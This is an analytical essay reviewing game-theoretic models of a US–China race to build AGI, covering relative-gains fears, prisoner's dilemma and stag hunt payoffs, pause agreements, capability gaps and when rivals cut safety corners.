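Ordinary economic growth turns into military power slowly. Even in the IMF economists' high case for AI, the ratio between rivals' military budgets would shift by less than 2% in a decade if each country kept spending the same share of its output on its armed forces.

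China could also respond by spending some of its own gain on weapons to offset America's. Morrow (1997) pointed out in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?* that a state that does this is still better off than without the trade, as long as it does not have to spend the whole gain. The IMF figures leave China plenty of room to do this. Its extra output would be worth about 43% as much as America's, so it could match American weapons spending dollar for dollar and keep some of its gain as long as the United States put less than about 43% of its own gain into weapons.

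Arming in response has costs that this sum leaves out. Fearon argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that when a state arms to deter others, it gets less value from peace. That makes it a greater threat to its neighbours and gives them a reason to arm more.

If AI produced the hundredfold income gap found in half of Sytsma's simulations, the laggard could not hope to match the leader's spending, because a little over 1% of the leader's economy would exceed the laggard's entire economy. A government that expects such a gap has good reason to fear a rival's gains, even if it has no ill will towards the rival.

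Some AI also needs almost no conversion into military strength. A government could use general-purpose models such as Kimi K3 for cyberattacks without first building a factory or training an army. According to *Trade in War*, a book about why states trade with their enemies, states at war tend to keep selling a product unless the enemy can quickly turn it into strength on the battlefield and the lost sales would cost the seller little. American policy towards China looks similar in peacetime. Washington restricts advanced chips but allows a great deal of other trade.

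Powell's other requirement is that a country could expect to gain more from fighting than it would lose. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each could lose far more in a war than it could win. This should reduce the fear considerably, though less so if one side expected AI to let it disable the other's weapons or do serious damage without going to war.

### Are there really two players?

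Snidal argues that relative gains matter less when more than two states are involved. That gives little comfort here, because frontier AI development is nearly a two-state contest. Lieshout adds that states are less sensitive to gaps when their capabilities differ greatly, but this doesn't help much either when one side trails by only months.

The wider AI economy has many more players, including Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all buy AI or supply parts for it. If the United States refused to trade with China, it might hold China back but fall behind countries that kept trading. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, predicted that such considerations would keep security fears about relative gains from hindering economic cooperation after the Cold War. He argued that with several great powers and shifting alliances, a state could seldom make itself safer by cutting economic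 ties, and that economic conflict could make a threat worse. The chip restrictions count against his prediction, at least for the technology that governments find most threatening.

### Allies, and China after 2001

Unequal gains alone do not seem to cause alarm, since they cause little between friendly countries. Europe is further behind the United States in building frontier models than China is. European officials worry about missing out on growth or losing access to foreign models, but they do not seem to fear that the United States will use its gains to attack them. Europe isn't racing hard, but this is weak evidence because it may be unable to. US chip restrictions are better evidence, because the toughest ones apply to China and not to the allies that also make advanced chips.

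Alliances do not remove the concern entirely. In the 1980s many Americans resented Japan's success in cars and chips, even though Japan was an ally that depended on American protection. That supports Grieco's view that k stays above zero even between allies. But the alliance and most of the trade survived, which suggests that k can be small.

China's rise is harder for Grieco to explain. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, with American support, when its economy was about an eighth the size of the American one. It is now about two-thirds the size. Trade was only one cause of that growth, but the United States kept trading with China while it happened. The IMF economists' high case for AI would change that ratio by only about one percentage point. Nye and Welch (2014) note in *Understanding Global Conflict and Cooperation* that members of Congress did complain about imbalances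 in this mutually beneficial trade, in much the same terms as Pliny the Elder used about Rome's trade with India.

A realist can reply that Washington made a mistake and has since corrected it. That may be right, but it treats realism as advice to states, when the theory is meant to explain their behavior. Powell's account fits the history more easily. In 2001 China was poor, war seemed remote, and China would need decades to turn its gains from selling shoes and furniture into military power. American concern grew as those conditions changed.

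Even open war does not always end trade. *Sleeping with the Enemy*, a statistical study of seven pairs of states since 1870, found that in most cases war had no significant impact on their trade with each other. The sample is small, but if fear of a rival's gains regularly outweighed a state's interest in its own gains, the effect should be clearest in wartime.

### How the fear can grow

A government cannot observe its rival's intentions, so its rivalry coefficient depends partly on what its officials and voters believe. Voters seem to care about relative gains. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, by Yeung and Quek, reports a survey experiment conducted during the trade war between China and the United States, which found that when both sides gain from trade, people want their own country to gain more. Politicians who want to present AI as a contest can appeal to that preference,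 although an opinion about trade is only weak evidence that a country would skip safety tests.

The fear could also start an AGI race. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the world was not yet in one, because governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. The paper cites work by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed it to be pursuing an AGI race. If the United States raced because it wrongly believed that China was racing, China might start to race in response.

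China can have a stronger reason to want to be first even if it does not care about relative gains (its own ψ is zero). If Washington minds China's gains and therefore refuses to sell it chips or access to the best models, second place becomes worse for China.

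## When the prize outweighs the shared risk

Cutting corners makes a country more likely to come first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone, including that country. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this tradeoff for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They find that a country with a careful rival has an incentive to cut corners only if the payoff gap is large enough relative to the shared risk, and they give a formula for the threshold.

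### The RAND model

Two countries each decide how to develop AGI without knowing what the other has decided. A country can take care, or it can cut corners by moving resources from reducing risks to going faster. Exactly one country will build AGI. What each country gets depends on four numbers.

- A is the value of building AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second. It is above zero because a country can still use AGI that its rival built.
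- c is the shared cost, which both countries pay if either of them cuts corners. It can stand for an expected loss, so that a 10% chance of a disaster worth 10 points counts as 1 point.
- x is the chance that a careful country comes first when its rival cuts corners. It is less than one half.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first.

Suppose the rival takes care. A country that also takes care can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it cuts corners instead, its chance of coming first rises to 1 − x, but it also pays the shared cost, so it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives

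gain from cutting corners = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Here 0.5 − x is how much cutting corners raises the country's chance of winning, and A − B is the payoff gap. Their product is the temptation to cut corners. If it is greater than c, the country cuts corners.

If the rival cuts corners, the country bears c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its choice. It gains the whole temptation by cutting corners too, and in this model it always should.

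The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. Both countries cutting corners is an equilibrium in either case, but both taking care is an equilibrium only in the coordination game.

For example, let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 0.3. Cutting corners raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and the payoff gap is 6, so the temptation is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If c is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's listed first.

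| | Country 2 takes care | Country 2 cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 takes care** | 7, 7 | 4.8, 7.2 |
| **Country 1 cuts corners** | 7.2, 4.8 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries end up with 6 points when they could have had 7. If c is 2, a country that cuts corners alone gets only 6.2 points, which is less than 7, so it has no reason to go first.

Cutting corners can raise a country's chance of winning by at most one half, so the temptation is less than half the payoff gap. If the gap is 6, a shared risk of 3 or more rules out a dilemma, however much speed a country gains by neglecting safety. If it gains very little speed, a much smaller risk is enough. When x is 0.45, for example, the temptation is only 0.3.

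A coordination game still leaves each government guessing what the other will do. RAND's payoffs imply that a country should take care if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is greater than the temptation divided by c. If the temptation is 1.2 and c is 2, it needs to be more than 60% confident. If c is 4, 30% is enough. (Abraham and colleagues do not calculate this figure, but they do stress that countries need ways to check on each other.)

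The model's most doubtful assumption is that both countries suffer the harm c if either cuts corners, even if the careful one builds AGI first. That makes sense if the harm comes from a military crisis between them, but less so if it comes from the winner losing control of its AI, because a careful winner would have a safer system.

Suppose instead that harm occurs only when the winner has cut corners. With x at 0.3, a country that cuts corners alone wins 70% of the time, so its expected harm is only 0.7c. The dilemma would then last until c reached about 1.7. But a country whose rival cuts corners would also have a reason to stay careful, since cutting corners too would raise the expected harm from 0.7c to c. If c were above 4, both countries would take care whatever the other did, so cutting corners is not always the best response to a rival that does.

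### A race that lasts for years

Countries make this choice repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues also studied a version with many rounds, in which countries choose again each round and AGI may arrive in any of them. The probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round is p. Until it arrives, each country earns returns from ordinary AI products.

If p is 80%, the countries can expect four rounds of these returns before AGI arrives, since the average number is p/(1 − p). Let C be a country's return per round when both take care, and F its return when it alone cuts corners. If each country has to stick to one choice throughout, mutual caution is stable when

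(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < p/(1 − p) × (C − F)

In the example with c at 1, the left side is 0.2. Mutual caution is stable if taking care earns over 0.05 points more per round than cutting corners, perhaps because customers pay extra for reliable systems. But interim returns can also undermine caution. With c at 2, the left side is −0.8, so mutual caution would be stable without interim returns. If cutting corners earned an extra 0.25 points per round, the right side would be −1, and the dilemma would return.

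Countries that can change course can also punish each other. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both take care until one of them cuts corners, and from then on both cut corners permanently. If we leave out the interim returns, we can see the effect of punishment alone. A country that cheats has better odds for only one round, before its rival starts cutting corners too. With p at 80%, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in that round, so the temptation is only 0.2 × 1.2, or 0.24. The cheating country still eventually bears the full shared cost. A shared cost of 1 was too small to prevent cheating in the single-round game, but here it is more than four times what is needed to prevent it.

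The punishment works only if the rival notices the cheating. If a country could hide what it was doing for nine rounds, AGI would have about an 87% chance of arriving in that time. The temptation would then be worth 1.04, and cheating would again be the better choice. The same would be true if both sides thought AGI was almost certain to arrive in the next round, because there would be no time left for punishment.

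Abraham and colleagues also assume that p stays the same whatever the countries do, so haste affects who builds AGI but not when. In a real race, haste would probably make AGI arrive sooner and leave fewer rounds in which to punish a country that cheats.

Other repeated-game models give less hopeful results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Repeated play, new weapons and the possibility of a first strike each make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

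### When one country has more at stake

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs and suggest studying unequal ones in later work. The calculation below extends their model to unequal payoffs, using invented numbers.

With x kept at 0.3 and c at 1, a country with a careful rival is tempted to cut corners only if its payoff gap is above 5, because 0.2 × 5 is 1. Suppose two countries are equally good at building AI. Country 1 values first place at 10 and second place at 4, a gap of 6. Country 2 values them at 8.5 and 5.5, a gap of 3.

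| | Country 2 takes care | Country 2 cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 takes care** | 7, 7 | 4.8, 6.6 |
| **Country 1 cuts corners** | 7.2, 5.4 | 6, 6 |

Country 1 does better by cutting corners whatever Country 2 does. If Country 1 took care, Country 2 would too, because it would get 7 points rather than 6.6. But Country 2 can see that Country 1 will cut corners, so it does the same and gets 6 points rather than 5.4. The only equilibrium is for both to cut corners.

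If each country instead has a gap of 4.5, the total is still 9. The temptation is then 0.9 for both, less than the value of 1 assigned to the shared risk, so mutual caution is stable. Uneven stakes alone can therefore lead both countries to cut corners, including the one with less to gain.

This happens only within a limited range. If both gaps are below 5, mutual caution is stable however unequal they are. If the average gap is above 5, making the gaps equal does not make mutual caution stable. Stability depends on the larger gap, so a payment from the winner to the loser might make a difference.

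China may have a smaller payoff gap than the United States. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States is more focused on building frontier models and China on spreading AI through its economy. If so, China could spread American models almost as well as its own, provided it had access to them. In this calculation, a small gap would not keep China out of a race that the United States had a strong reason to start.

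A disagreement about the danger can have the same effect as uneven stakes. Suppose both gaps are 4.5, but Country 1's government believes the shared cost is only 0.5. Country 1 cuts corners, and Country 2 follows even though it has judged the danger correctly.

The result is weaker if a second country cutting corners adds further risk. If it adds 0.7 points of harm to each side, Country 2 gets 5.3 points by cutting corners too and 5.4 by staying careful, so it stays careful and Country 1 cuts corners alone. Extra risk seems likely if both countries are running dangerous experiments, but less so if one unsafe system is enough to cause the whole disaster.

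### What if nobody builds it?

People who favour racing often argue that stopping is impossible. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes one of them: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The post disputes the common view that this makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

Here the countries choose whether to build superintelligence at all. If neither builds it, both get 0. A country that builds it alone has some chance, P, of losing control, which means doom for everyone. Otherwise it gets W, the value of winning, and its rival gets the loser's payoff. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Doom is worth D, a negative number whose size is |D|.

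Suppose the rival pauses. A country that also pauses gets 0, while one that builds can expect (1 − P)W − P|D|. Pausing is better if P is greater than

W / (W + |D|)

The game is a stag hunt above this threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. But they run companies, and the governments that would have to agree to a pause may have quite different estimates.

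The loser's payoff does not appear in the threshold for breaking the pause, because a country that builds while its rival pauses cannot come second.

RAND, which models how carefully countries build AGI, reaches a different rule because it assumes that one of them is certain to build it. Countries that are careful are still in a race, and one of them still loses, so each has to consider the difference between A and B. The post models whether countries build superintelligence at all, and two countries that pause can both keep what they have.

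A pause may even be harder to keep than a careful race. If winning is worth 10 points, a country that breaks a pause is sure to win them as long as it keeps control of its AI. If the chance of doom is small, the expected harm therefore has to be almost 10 points to deter that country. In RAND's example, cheating raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 70%, so harm of just over 1.2 points is enough to deter it. The post's conclusion is more hopeful because doom is so much worse in its example. If doom means losing 990 points, a 10% chance of it is 99 points of expected harm.

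The loser's payoff still matters when neither side is sure what the other will do. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, a country should pause if it is more than about 44% confident that its rival will pause. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be about 62% confident. A terrible second place does not turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make the pause more fragile. (Both percentages follow from the post's payoffs, although the post does not calculate them.)

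RAND's assumption fits a world where many companies are already trying to build AGI and a pause would have to stop them all. The post's game applies only if governments could stop them. In that game, the chance of doom is the same whether a country builds alone or in a race, so the game does not address whether racing makes builders less careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also lets each state pause, but adds a capability gap, which may let the leader pause while it is ahead and tempt the laggard to cut corners.

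### The suicide region

In finance theory, it is often better to delay an irreversible investment when its outcome is very uncertain. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China seem to be speeding up AGI development even though it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan argues that they do so because the possible catastrophe does not affect the decision about when to deploy.

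In Tan's model, a country compares deploying AGI itself with letting its rival deploy it. The AGI may be aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, or it may cause a catastrophe that hurts both countries equally. Take an AGI worth 25 points, with an 80% chance of being aligned and a catastrophe that would cost each country 100 points. Deploying it costs 10 points, and the country that comes second gets nothing from it. (The numbers are invented.)

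- The country that deploys can expect 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −10.
- The country that waits can expect −0.2 × 100, or −20.

Deploying is better by 10 points, even though the country expects a net loss. If the catastrophe cost 1,000 points instead of 100, the payoffs would be −190 for deploying and −200 for not deploying, still a difference of 10. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether or not the country deploys, so it doesn't affect which option is better.

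With these numbers, a country does better to deploy than to wait once the AGI is worth more than 12.5 points, but only above 37.5 points does it expect to end up better off than if AGI did not exist. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where a country deploys at an expected loss because it fears its rival will deploy. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until the AGI was worth 62.5 points. A worse catastrophe widens the suicide region by raising its upper limit without changing the lower one.

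Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. If it waits, it now expects to lose 30 points rather than 20, so its advantage from deploying first doubles to 20. Tan calls the extra 10 points the saviour premium. Tan therefore doubts that a smaller disaster would frighten countries into slowing down, since each might conclude that it had to deploy before a rival it considered careless. But the premium can also be negative. If the country thought its rival's AGI had a 95% chance of being aligned, it would do better to let the rival go first.

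The argument's weak point is that at least one country deploys in both cases Tan compares. If neither deployed, each would get 0, which is much better than −10. Tan points out that the size of the catastrophe does matter in a nuclear standoff, because a country that holds its fire survives. It would also matter for AGI if one country's restraint led its rival to hold back too. The catastrophe cancels out for a government that is sure its rival is about to deploy, just as c does in RAND's model when the rival has already cut corners.

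The comparison also leaves out the value of both countries waiting. Tan assumes that more research makes alignment more likely, so the AGI would have a higher chance of being aligned if both waited a year. But Tan compares only deployment by one country or the other at the same moment, and gives the AGI the same chance of being aligned in either case.

Tan sees a use for monitoring, since a country that can see its rival is years away from AGI has time to be careful. Once the rival gets close, though, the same information could panic the laggard into deploying something unsafe, so Tan recommends combining monitoring with some way to share the prize.

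The model is consistent with what the United States and China have done, but so is the simpler explanation that their governments are speeding up because they think a catastrophe is very unlikely. Their behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

### The case that racing is self-defeating

A year before Tan's paper, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that states care above all about survival. They then ask what else would follow from these assumptions.

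A rival that foresaw such an advantage would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A builder that lost control of a system able to defeat a superpower might not survive. If it kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to seize power at home, which in the United States could destroy the democracy the project was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will. That supports their claim that inspectors do not have to catch every violation, but the threshold is this low because the example values mutual restraint far above any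 other outcome. Nobody has measured how much better mutual restraint would actually be, and the threshold in RAND's example was 60%.

Another of their examples shows why countries might race anyway. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would therefore build. It would hold back if a verifiable agreement with China brought the 20% below 10%. Tan in effect assumes a 100% chance that China will build if the United States doesn't.

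Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could reduce it, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They admit this might change if developers learned to train such systems across many small sites. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less optimistic in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They argue that civilian and military uses of AI are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but expect a superintelligence project to stand out.

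*Against racing to AGI* makes a similar case by starting with a prisoner's dilemma and revising its payoffs in three steps. The table gives one country's payoffs at each stage.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
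| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. In the last row, a country does best if both hold back, so the game has become a stag hunt.

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma because the dangers reduce the payoff only when both countries race. A country that raced alone would face many of the same dangers. If those dangers cut its payoff from 4 to below 3, the dilemma would disappear, even if the winner were certain to dominate and neither country hoped for cooperation. RAND's model does subtract the shared harm when one country races alone, which is why a large enough risk can end the dilemma in that model.

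The paper gives several reasons to doubt that the winner would dominate. A country might need to be many steps ahead to do so, and a rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got that far. James Fearon, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The rival could use decoys, and the attacker could never test its plan in the real world. If he is right, coming second is less dangerous and the payoff gap is smaller.

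*Against racing to AGI* also describes how haste could harm safety even if nobody cut the safety budget. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Safety tests are also much less useful if a country in a hurry will not stop when a model fails them.

The paper does not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. It argues that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races can cause its rival to do the same. This is a fair objection to models where the players choose independently, but it does not help a government with good evidence of a rival's secret project.

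Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and questions whether speed is in a country's interest at all. She accepts that the people building AI are moving fast and say they are racing, but argues that speed does not clearly serve even their selfish interests. In RAND's terms, a country can hurry even when c is greater than the temptation, either because it expects its rival to hurry or because it has misjudged its own interests.

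### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection that haste could reduce the danger of war. She thinks the main danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. A state that cannot tell whether a rival is preparing to defend itself or to attack tends to assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's plans and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and more open path to AGI would shorten the period of uncertainty.

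Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent wars. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions, and to see risks in their own plans. If both sides ran similar simulations, they might make similar forecasts and be less likely to misread each other.

She considers several objections. Slow, fragmented development could produce a patchwork of secret, unpredictable systems that fall just short of AGI. Governments might trust forecasts built on false assumptions, or a system might invent something in the middle of a crisis. She proposes combining speed with openness. Countries could publish test results and let others track their computing power and energy use, and armed forces could practise dealing with errors before a real emergency. She concedes that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may fall behind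 one that does not.

Much of the benefit she describes comes from openness, and countries could be open without hurrying. Speed helps only by shortening the uncertain period, which she expects to be long, with full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the uncertain period will be short even if nobody tries to shorten it.

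Brundage mainly objects that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable and armed forces adopt it. Kreps worries mainly about misunderstandings between governments, while Brundage also worries about accidents and misuse. Two governments could understand each other perfectly and still both neglect safety, as the countries do in RAND's prisoner's dilemma, where each knows all the payoffs.

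The collection's editors say competitive pressure could make openness less likely. A government that believes it is a few months from a decisive lead has a reason to hide how close it is, especially if a rival might attack its data centres to stop it.

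## Which country cuts corners: the leader, the laggard or near-equals

RAND's model gives two equally careful countries an even chance of building AGI first. This is a simplification, because American developers are several months ahead. A country with a lead may have time for more safety work than its rival, while a country that is behind may see taking a risk as its only way to win. Existing models of races with a capability gap differ on which side is more dangerous.

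### How a lead makes room for safety

The oldest of these models, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, it has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk, because only the winner finishes.

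A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Enmity, e, is therefore the gap between a team's payoff from winning safely and its payoff when a rival does. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). To overtake a leader with safety level s, the laggard has to set its own safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win, and could expect about s − Δ points. If it let the leader win, it could expect (1 − e)s. So the laggard has no reason to overtake if

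s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe. If it is 0.2 ahead, its safety level is 0.4, and it has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If it is only 0.05 ahead, the chance rises to 90%. The laggard takes even fewer precautions but loses anyway, so the danger comes from the leader, which cuts corners because its rival is close enough to overtake it.

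Dropping all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score in the model, so a lead in months can be converted to the model's units by dividing it by the number of months that dropping them would save. If a developer could save 14 months this way, a seven-month lead would equal 0.5, and with enmity at 1 the leader would have an even chance of causing a disaster. If it could save only five months, the same lead would equal 1.4, and the leader could be completely safe.

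### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ (mu). If μ is 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by dropping all its precautions. If μ is much larger, the most capable team usually wins.

When teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own, they all choose the same safety level, s. With two teams, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s − (1 − e)s = es more than losing, so the expected gain is esε/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when es/μ = 1/2, so the safety level is μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. With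 n teams, it is μ/(ne).

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. With two teams, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), capped at 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster for some example values, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
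|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. The race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because no team can tell that it is weak or that a rival is close. In 2013 the researchers thought this was roughly the case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. It describes 2026 poorly, because developers now compare their models on public tests every month.

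The last two columns are more useful to compare, and neither case is always safer. When teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if the other team is weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner takes big risks if the two are close. As skill matters more (higher μ), it becomes much less likely that both teams are weak, but only somewhat less likely that they are close. Secrecy is therefore safer when skill matters a great deal and enmity is high.

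Adding teams usually increases the danger, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is large, because a weak team is then less likely to win against many rivals. In that case, with enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

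Two recent models of competing companies support the usual result that more competitors make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found that laboratories race harder when there are more of them, because each takes into account a smaller share of the harm its speed may cause. A race between two countries that each have several leading companies may therefore be more dangerous than a two-player model suggests.

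### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the laggard can cause a disaster only if it wins the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers a laggard that can deploy a crude system before it understands the risks.

In the model, two countries learn about a technology by moving at random through three levels of knowledge. At the third level, a country can use the technology with no risk of disaster. Before that, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

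A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on enmity. In this example, deploying a basic version of the technology has a 40% chance of settling the contest immediately. For a state with second-level knowledge, that 40% is made up of a 39% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. For a laggard with first-level knowledge, it is made up of a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster.

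If two equally advanced countries at the second level both wait, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth −e/2, where e is enmity. If one deploys the basic version, it has a 40% chance of winning immediately instead of facing those even odds, but it also takes on an expected loss of 0.01. It therefore gains by deploying if 0.4 × e/2 is more than 0.01, which means enmity above 0.05.

A laggard that is sure to lose if it waits gains by deploying if enmity, e, is above 0.25. Deploying gives it a 40% chance of avoiding a loss of e, but also brings an expected loss of 0.10. In the full model, the laggard might catch up while it waits, so enmity would have to be higher than 0.25 for it to gain by deploying.

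This gives three cases:

- If enmity is below 0.05, nobody deploys early.
- If it is between 0.05 and 0.25, equals deploy the basic version but a laggard waits, so there is more risk when the two are level.
- If it is well above 0.25, the laggard gambles. When its gamble settles the contest, the result is a disaster one time in four. If the laggard had caught up first, it could have deployed an equally powerful version with only a one in 40 chance of this.

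Stafford and colleagues proved that this result holds more generally, provided the basic version is safe enough for a state that understands it well. They conclude that catching up makes a hostile and capable laggard less dangerous. A laggard so far behind that even a gamble would probably fail tends to wait, even if it is hostile to the leader. In the example, if its crude system still had a 10% chance of disaster but only a 2% chance of winning, it would gamble only if enmity were above about 0.83.

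The leader may respond by hurrying and cutting corners too, partly because it doesn't trust the laggard to be careful. Winning quickly would end the contest before the laggard could cause a disaster.

Better safety research can also increase the overall danger in this model. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and the leader starts one level ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, there is a stable outcome in which neither state uses it. If researchers reduce the risk to 16%, both states always use the most powerful version they can build, and the overall danger rises. Economists call this risk compensation. It matters less between bitter enemies, who may already be using their most dangerous systems.

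These results describe the best case, because Stafford and colleagues use the least dangerous stable outcome when there is more than one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to their claim about laggards, as participants who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often.

### Decisiveness and luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is ahead by any amount is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of that model but added luck. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, as before, and its chance of winning is

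1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 62% if m is 5 and 99% if m is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain in speed greatly raises the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as researchers learn what they have to do. Around 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates were much better, and the American government was far more willing to spend heavily on speed.

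Decisiveness also affects whether states should reveal how capable they are. When capabilities are public, states that are far apart can relax, but close rivals learn that a small cut in safety might win the race. Close rivals have less reason to cut corners if luck plays a large part. Under secrecy, a state that knows it is weak still gambles on safety because it suspects it is behind. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above about 6, and safer when it is below.

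The advantage of secrecy in this example does not keep growing as races become more decisive. If luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give about a 49% chance of disaster with or without secrecy.

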